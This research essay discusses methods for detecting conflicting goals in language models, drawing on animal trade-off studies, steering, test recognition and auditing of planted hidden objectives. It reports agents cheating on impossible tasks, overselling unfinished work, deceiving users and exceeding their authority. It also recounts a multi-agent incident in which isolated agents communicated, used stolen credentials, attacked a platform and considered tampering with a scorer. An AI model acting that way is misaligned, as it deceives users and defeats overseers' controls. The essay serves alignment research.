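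Two vectors added to a model can partly cancel before the model processes them. Sofroniew and colleagues found that vectors for opposed emotions, such as joy and sadness, point partly in opposite directions. If two vectors of length 1 have a similarity of −0.5, adding 0.05 of each leaves only 0.025 along either one. The model would then seem undecided because of this cancelling. In a hen, each electrode excites its own patch of tissue, and any cancelling happens in the brain. To avoid the problem in models, researchers should choose vectors with a similarity near zero or remove the part they share.

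### Looking for a signal of the conflict itself

A researcher could also look for internal activity that appears only when two goals conflict, without strengthening either goal. The features behind answer thrashing are not a clear example, because they reflect a conflict between a memorised answer and a calculation. Some emotion vectors come closer. The "angry" vector was active while Sonnet 4.5 considered a request to make a game more engaging for young, low-income players who spent heavily, and it weakened as the model refused. But a vector that responds to harmful requests would show the same pattern without any conflict. The "unsettled" and "paranoid" vectors were active when the model kept rechecking its work, but this may reflect only uncertainty.

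Sofroniew and colleagues also found a pattern for "deflected" emotion, when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. This is a mismatch between a state and its expression. The pattern can't serve as a general detector of conflict, because a model can express two conflicting goals openly.

They looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including emotions the character was hiding. It was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions, compared with 6.7% by chance. On ordinary documents, however, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. The classifier had apparently learned quirks of the training dialogues. A conflict detector could likewise do well on the scenarios used to train it and fail elsewhere.

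A factorial design would give a detector a better start. The researcher would record a model's activity in matched scenarios with both goals, with each goal alone and with neither, then calculate

conflict signal = both − goal A only − goal B only + neither

Suppose the activity along some direction is 1 with neither goal, 3 with goal A and 4 with goal B. If the two effects add, the activity with both goals will be 6 and the conflict signal will be 0. If the activity is 10 instead, the signal is 4, and something in the model responds to the combination. The shock-sensitive cells in the flies also respond to a combination, because they quiet down only when the fly is hungry and smells food.

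The researcher would have to repeat the calculation with two goals that one action can serve, since a model may respond to any pair of goals, even if they don't conflict. The researcher could also test two contradictory facts. If the signal appears only for conflicting goals, steering could show whether it affects the model's behavior. If it does, subtracting it during a real conflict should change how often the model reverses its decision or refers the decision to a person, without changing its answers to ordinary questions.

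## Could a model give the same results without any competing goals?

In most of the methods described so far, researchers infer that two drives or goals are competing when a subject gives up more of one thing as another gets larger, or wavers when the two are evenly matched. But other processes can produce the same choices, so a researcher could fit a curve closely to those choices and still be wrong about the goals behind them.

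### A worm that risks harm for a smell

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In experiments that Brown and Birch review, researchers put a harmful barrier of copper ions or fructose between worms and a source of diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually signals food. Worms crossed more often when the smell was stronger, when the barrier was weaker, or when they had gone a few hours without food. These titration and deprivation results are what we would expect from an animal that weighs hunger against danger.

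Biologists have mapped the worm's nervous system, so they can see how little this takes. One pair of neurons responds to diacetyl and another pair to fructose. Their signals meet in a neuron that in effect adds them up:

tendency to go forward = w_D × diacetyl − w_F × fructose

Here w_D and w_F are the strengths of the two connections. In some cases, three neurons are enough for the whole decision. Fasting makes the worm bolder by suppressing a feedback loop that normally strengthens the fructose signal.

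This formula has the same form as the one Jaipersaud and Creager fitted to their 252 goal conflicts, with the importance of the goal replacing diacetyl and the severity of the harm replacing fructose. A good fit therefore can't show that a language model is doing anything more complex than the worm does. Some species of the parasitic wasps described earlier do something even simpler, leaving a patch of hosts by a fixed rule.

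The best way to answer this is to look at what the signals respond to. The worm shows no sign of distinguishing diacetyl from food, although diacetyl isn't food. Hermit crabs, by contrast, judge a shell by its size, weight, fit and colour, using sight, touch or memory, and they can evaluate kinds of shell they have never encountered. Their choices depend on the shell as a whole, so no single cue explains them.

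Researchers can make the same distinction in a language model by separating a word from the outcome it usually goes with. When PropensityBench changed only the forbidden tool's name to a harmless-sounding one, o4-mini used the tool far more often. Much of the model's earlier restraint was therefore a response to the name, like the worm's response to the smell. Restraint that continues after the name changes is better evidence of a goal.

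Researchers can detect a fixed rule by changing the surroundings. In a habitat where rich patches are unusually common, a wasp with a fixed rule would stay too long in poor ones. Similarly, if a model refuses every request to switch off a safety alarm, a researcher can add a case where a faulty alarm is locking people inside a building. A model with the goal of keeping people safe should treat that case differently.

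### A separate question about feeling

Much of the animal research on trade-offs was meant to find out whether animals feel pain. Brown and Birch list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off. Four involve conscious feeling: deliberating about feelings, feelings that compete directly, a single feeling that captures attention, and habits learned through past feelings. The other three are unconscious: states that suppress one another, habits learned from a reward signal, and fixed rules.

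They conclude that the trade-offs found in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees are some evidence of feeling, though far from conclusive. The worm's trade-offs have none of the features that would make them good evidence, but that doesn't prove the worm feels nothing.

Competing tendencies don't require feeling. The worm tends both to approach and to withdraw, whether or not it feels anything. Predicting whether an agent will falsify a record requires knowing which of its goals is stronger and what could reverse the order. Showing that a model has two opposed goals also doesn't show that it suffers from the conflict. Keeling and colleagues add that inferring feeling from an animal's trade-offs relies partly on how similar its nervous system is to ours, and language models lack that similarity.

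### Repeating what people do in stories

Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about people in difficult situations. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have described a "gaming problem", in which a system trained on such text produces the outward signs of feeling without having any. The same worry applies to goals:

1. Human writing contains many examples of people torn between, say, honesty and success.
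2. A model trained to predict this writing learns what such people usually do.
3. A prompt that describes a dilemma brings out the pattern.
4. The model's answer is therefore evidence about people in stories, and not about its own goals.

The first three steps are hard to deny. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. They also asked 162 people how motivated a typical human, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of those tasks. The models' ratings correlated with people's expectations of humans (0.47) and of AI (0.39), although the two sets of expectations were unrelated. Together, the expectations accounted for 43% of the variation in the models' ratings.

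Some of the ratings make little sense as facts about a language model. People expected humans, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter, yet the models reported high motivation to do so. Models were also more likely to choose a task if the prompt offered $1,000 for completing it, though they could not receive or spend the money.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a tendency can be a goal regardless of where it came from. Children, for example, learn honesty partly by copying. If a model avoids deceiving users even in situations unlike any story, it has a goal of avoiding deception, even if it learned to do so from novels. Imitation is a rival explanation only when the behaviour depends on recognising a familiar plot, much as writing 48 probably depended on recognising one triangle problem.

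To test whether a model is recalling a familiar answer, researchers can rewrite the case so that this answer is wrong. Anthropic did this with a chart-reading test after finding that most of the test's questions and answers appeared in Claude Mythos Preview's pretraining text. It rewrote 100 items so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. The model scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, so memorised answers probably contributed little to its score.

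A dilemma also needs to be rewritten so that the familiar ending no longer serves the goal being tested. In a familiar story, an accountant finds a second set of books and publishes it to expose fraud. In the rewritten version, the second set is a training exercise that contains employees' real salaries, so publishing it would expose no fraud and would harm the employees. A model that follows the familiar plot will still publish it, but a model with the goal of protecting people from harm should not.

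### When a model recognises a test

Researchers usually set up goal conflicts with invented companies, conveniently placed emails and agents with unusual powers. Current models often recognise such scenarios as tests. Some write this in their reasoning, but a model may also recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic tried to measure this unwritten recognition in Mythos Preview, and also tried inhibiting the internal representations behind it.

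If recognition improved a model's behaviour by the same amount in every version of a test, the comparisons between versions would still be useful. It does more damage when it depends on the quantity the researcher is varying. In this invented example, a model does harm in 2% of the runs it recognises as tests and 40% of the others. Raising the stakes has no effect on either rate, but dramatic stakes make the scenario look more artificial:

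| Stakes | Runs recognised as a test | Overall rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 36% |
| High | 60% | 17% |

The overall rate falls by more than half, and a researcher who fitted a titration curve would conclude that the model gives the stakes considerable weight.

*When agents prefer hacking to failure* compares how often Claude Opus 4 cheated in runs where it wrote that it was being evaluated and runs where it wrote that it was in real use. This is a sensible first check, but the runs may differ in other ways. For example, an impossible task could lead an agent both to write that it is being evaluated and to cheat. A better experiment would keep the task the same and vary the clues that it is a test, for instance by replacing the invented company's implausible emails with ordinary ones.

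Another reply is to compare the test with ordinary work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour in its own assessment. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. So honesty and finishing a task already conflict in realistic work, and researchers can study that conflict without inventing a blackmail scenario. But records of ordinary work don't vary the stakes in steps, so they can't replace a titration.

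### Whose goals are they?

A model can write as a nurse, a pirate or a ruthless trader, depending on the prompt. One objection is that any goals belong to these characters, not to the model. If so, a researcher who pools the results of many prompts would be averaging the behavior of different characters and attributing the average to a single subject that doesn't exist.

Some of the evidence fits this view. GPT-4o gave up points for pleasure on both of Keeling's scales but gave them up to avoid pain on only one. Keeling and colleagues point out that calling this unreliable plausibly assumes a unified subject that ought to be consistent. Mowshowitz warns that the model answering Anthropic's staff in a welfare interview may be one persona out of many. *Some promising research directions in AI welfare* lists the relationship between the model, the assistant and its other personas among the questions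 that still need work.

The definition of a goal does not require a single subject, however. A goal can belong to a model in a particular role, and a company that uses a model as a bookkeeper mostly needs to know how it behaves in that role. Researchers can measure how far a goal extends beyond one role. Suppose the bookkeeper stops asking permission to open private records once each request takes four turns. If the limit is between three and five turns when the same model plays a librarian, a travel agent and a game character, the goal of protecting privacy is common to all four roles. If it ranges from zero to ten turns, it depends mostly on the role.

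A change of role may also leave the goals in place and alter only the balance between them. A male stickleback attacks at his nest and flees when he is far from it, and we treat this as a shift in the balance between drives within one animal.

### If training hides the signs

The objections so far concern results that suggest a conflict when there isn't one. Training could also remove the signs of a conflict without resolving it, for instance if raters prefer calm and decisive answers.

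The psychiatrist who assessed an early version of Mythos Preview for Anthropic similarly predicted, according to Anthropic's system card, that the model would carry distress about failure and probably suppress it to perform well. This is weak evidence because it is an interpretation of conversations by someone trained to look for hidden distress. Steering experiments have shown more directly that a model's text can be calm even when the model is strongly pushed towards cheating.

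Anthropic sometimes used indicators of negative emotion to find and fix badly framed training tasks. Fixing an impossible task removes a cause of the distress, but penalising text that expresses distress may remove only the evidence of it. Using internal readings instead of text doesn't avoid this problem, because developers could end up optimising those readings too, as Mowshowitz notes.

Choices can reveal a conflict even when the model shows no hesitation. A researcher can take copies of the model from before and after the training and remove one side of the conflict in each. Suppose that removing the pressure to finish a task raises honest reporting from 50% to 95% in both copies, but the later copy reverses its answers only a tenth as often as the earlier one. The training has then made reversals, a sign of the conflict, less common without removing the conflict. If the later copy instead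 reports honestly 95% of the time with or without the pressure, the conflict has probably gone. Anyone who still claimed that the conflict was hidden would have to name a result that could prove them wrong.

### What models report and what they choose

Asking a model about its goals would be much easier than running any of these experiments, but the findings of two studies differ on how well a model's answers predict its behaviour.

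Nahum and colleagues offered models each pair of tasks twice, in separate sessions. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. When it switched, its ratings of the two tasks did not reliably differ. Ratings also correlated with how well the model did a task, at 0.33 for ratings made beforehand and 0.41 for ratings made afterwards.

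Eleos AI Research found a much weaker link between stated preferences and choices. According to Anthropic's summary of the Eleos assessment, Mythos Preview was largely consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but among harmless tasks these stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, yet didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

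The word "harmless" may explain much of the disagreement. Nahum's tasks included illegal, unethical and physically impossible ones, which models can easily rate low and avoid. Imagine 100 tasks, of which 20 are harmful. The model rates all the harmful ones at 0 and never picks one over a harmless task, but its ratings of the other 80 are unrelated to its choices. In random pairs, 32% contain exactly one harmful task, and the ratings predict every one of those choices. They predict half of the rest by chance, for 66% overall. A researcher could easily take this for a modest link between reports and preferences in general, even though the ratings predict choices between harmless tasks no better than chance.

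Difficulty could similarly explain part of the correlation with performance. A model asked to count to a billion will report low motivation and do the task badly. Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by keeping the tasks the same and adding discouraging messages, which reduced both effort and quality. But one of those messages said there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try.

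Neither the ratings nor the choices in that study required the model to give anything up, since the researchers stopped it after it chose a task and before it began. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) uses a more demanding design. The researchers first let models move freely around a virtual environment, then attached costs and rewards to the options to see whether the models' decisions changed. Adding costs matters because a stated preference that disappears at the smallest cost is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

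Mythos Preview was reluctant to write "corporate positivity-speak", but this changed its choices only when Eleos described the user as indifferent. The model had reported its reluctance accurately, but the user's wishes normally overrode it, which suggests another reason for the mismatch between its reports and its choices. If the same is true of creative tasks, the model's reports should predict its choices better when it learns that the user has no preference between the two tasks. If they don't, the model has probably just learned to say that it likes creative work. That is plausible because Eleos found that the model's reported beliefs closely matched what Claude's constitution says about Claude's nature.

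Anthropic notes that Claude Mythos 5's responses repeatedly included requests for the company to check such self-reports against evidence of the model's internal states. This is good advice, but the requests are also self-reports, and training may have produced them.

### Why did 700 agents join an attack?

After a serious incident, investigators often have only the record of what agents did and wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

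METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why. METR used AI agents to tag the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
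| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, so the average agent had nearly four reasons. We can't tell from such a list which reasons an agent would have acted on if it had no others. METR also had each agent's main motive classified. It was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%, but METR thought the two were often hard to distinguish.

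An experiment could separate them by giving an agent the scorer's code before it learns of the attack. If the agent then stays out of the attack, wanting information about the scorer was necessary for joining. METR couldn't run this experiment with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The tags are also uncertain, because METR didn't have time to check them closely and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

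Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely changed what they did. They may have had a weak goal of staying within scope, or just a habit of noting the rule without acting on it. The exceptions are more informative. One agent refused to take part at all. Another, which had found the stolen credentials and devised the first malicious upload, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because the email would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). A narrow trained refusal would explain why this agent rejected one kind of act while carrying out others as well as a broad goal would.

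A model with a single goal can also write text that compares two options. One agent considered tampering with the scorer but decided against it after estimating a gain of less than 5% and a risk of perhaps more than 20%. Both figures apparently referred to its own chance of passing.

Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, and wrote about helping the group. Many already believed they would fail because they had seen the hidden string illegitimately. These agents had little to lose by volunteering, so their choice is weak evidence of a strong goal to help others. Agents that still expected to pass would be a much better test.

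According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of the most serious incidents to establish what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators can use the transcripts to come up with motives to test, but to identify which ones mattered, they will usually need to run the model again with one of them removed.

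### Checking a method on planted goals

A doctor who doubts a blood test can try it on samples from people known to have the disease. Researchers can run the same kind of check, called a positive control, by training a goal into a language model and seeing whether a method finds it. They also need to test the method on models without the planted goal to find out how often it gives false positives.

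In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the programs that score answers during training, would score highly. This included odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes. The model also exploited supposed flaws in reward models that it hadn't been rewarded for exploiting in training, which is a good sign that it had learned a general goal and not a list of tricks. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its goal, and three found it. The fourth team didn't, but it could only talk to the model and couldn't see its weights or training data.

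In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same problem to an AI investigator. A single investigation found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

These rates determine how much a negative result is worth. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the method raises a false alarm in 5% of models without one. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls as follows:

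| Share of planted goals the method finds | Chance of a hidden goal after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 13% | 48% |
| 42% | 38% |
| 90% | 10% |

With a 13% hit rate, finding nothing is almost no reassurance.

The way researchers plant a goal affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Behaviours planted by training on documents about them were easier to uncover than those planted by training on examples. A method that finds an easily detected planted goal may therefore still miss one that arose in ordinary training.

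An easier kind of control puts the goal in the prompt. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 records of agents at work, including some in which METR told the agent to misbehave and others in which the agent misbehaved unprompted. Researchers know what the prompted agents were told to do. But a detector that does well on those records may only have learned to recognize when an agent is following a bad instruction, so it also has to do well on the unprompted ones.

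Each of these controls involves only one hidden goal or behaviour. To check a method for detecting goal conflict, researchers would need to plant two goals in a model and know which is stronger. They would also need a decoy, such as a model trained to write agonised reasoning before choices it always makes the same way, to make sure the method isn't just detecting a style of writing.

### An experiment on honesty and unfinished work

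One experiment could combine these checks. An agent has to repair a program until it passes 20 tests, then write a status report for the user. No program can pass the last test, but the agent isn't told this. It can either admit that the job is incomplete or report success. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* found that agents often cheat on impossible tasks, even when the prompt forbids it, so at least some models should be tempted to report success.

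The researcher keeps the work the same but varies the stakes in four steps by changing what the program is for: a class exercise, sorting holiday photos, billing customers, or calculating drug doses in a hospital. Each agent continues from a copied session in which either 2 or 20 attempts have failed. The session with 2 failures also contains 18 successful calls, so both sessions are the same length.

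The first measure is whether the report oversells the work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts a report as overselling if it would give a reasonable user a materially better impression than the evidence supports, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. Raters would apply this definition without knowing the stakes or the number of failures.

The second measure is how often the agent runs a full check of the program before vouching for it, which doesn't depend on the wording of the report. The check uses up turns that the agent needs for another job the user has requested.

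Three explanations predict different results. The imitating agent behaves as people do in stories about high stakes, and the confused agent has lost track of which tests failed. All the numbers are invented, and each pair gives the rate at the lowest and then the highest stakes:

| Measurement | Competing goals | Imitation | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling after 2 failures | 40% → 10% | 40% → 10% | 30% → 30% |
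| Overselling after 20 failures | 60% → 20% | 60% → 20% | 50% → 50% |
| Overselling after 2 failures, with the stakes implied only by the files | 40% → 12% | 40% → 38% | 30% → 30% |
| Overselling after 2 failures, with the failed test shown beside the report form | 38% → 9% | 38% → 9% | 2% → 2% |
| Running the full check after 2 failures | 20% → 60% | 20% → 22% | 20% → 20% |

The first two rows describe the usual titration, which can't separate competing goals from imitation. The test in the third row can separate them because it removes the dramatic description and leaves only facts, such as a column of drug names. Afterwards, the researcher should ask a copy of the agent what the program is for, since an agent that hasn't worked out the stakes can't respond to them. The test in the fourth row identifies confusion.

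If the results match the first column, the researcher can compare the effects of failure and stakes. The 18 additional failures raise the log-odds of overselling by about 0.8 at both ends of the stakes scale. Raising the stakes three steps, from lowest to highest, lowers the log-odds by about 1.8, or 0.6 per step. So the additional failures offset a rise of about 1.4 steps in stakes.

For the planted-goal control, the researcher trains ten copies of the model to hide a failure whenever admitting it would leave a job unfinished. The training uses unrelated jobs, such as translation and travel booking. Ten other copies get the same amount of training on the same jobs but aren't taught to hide failures. A colleague who doesn't know which copies are which runs the experiment on all twenty and picks out those that put finishing the job ahead of honesty. If the colleague identifies nine of the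 planted copies and wrongly picks one of the others, the experiment can detect this goal, at least when training has made it strong. If the colleague picks five from each group, the experiment can't detect even a goal known to be there, and we could learn very little from a flat result in the original model.
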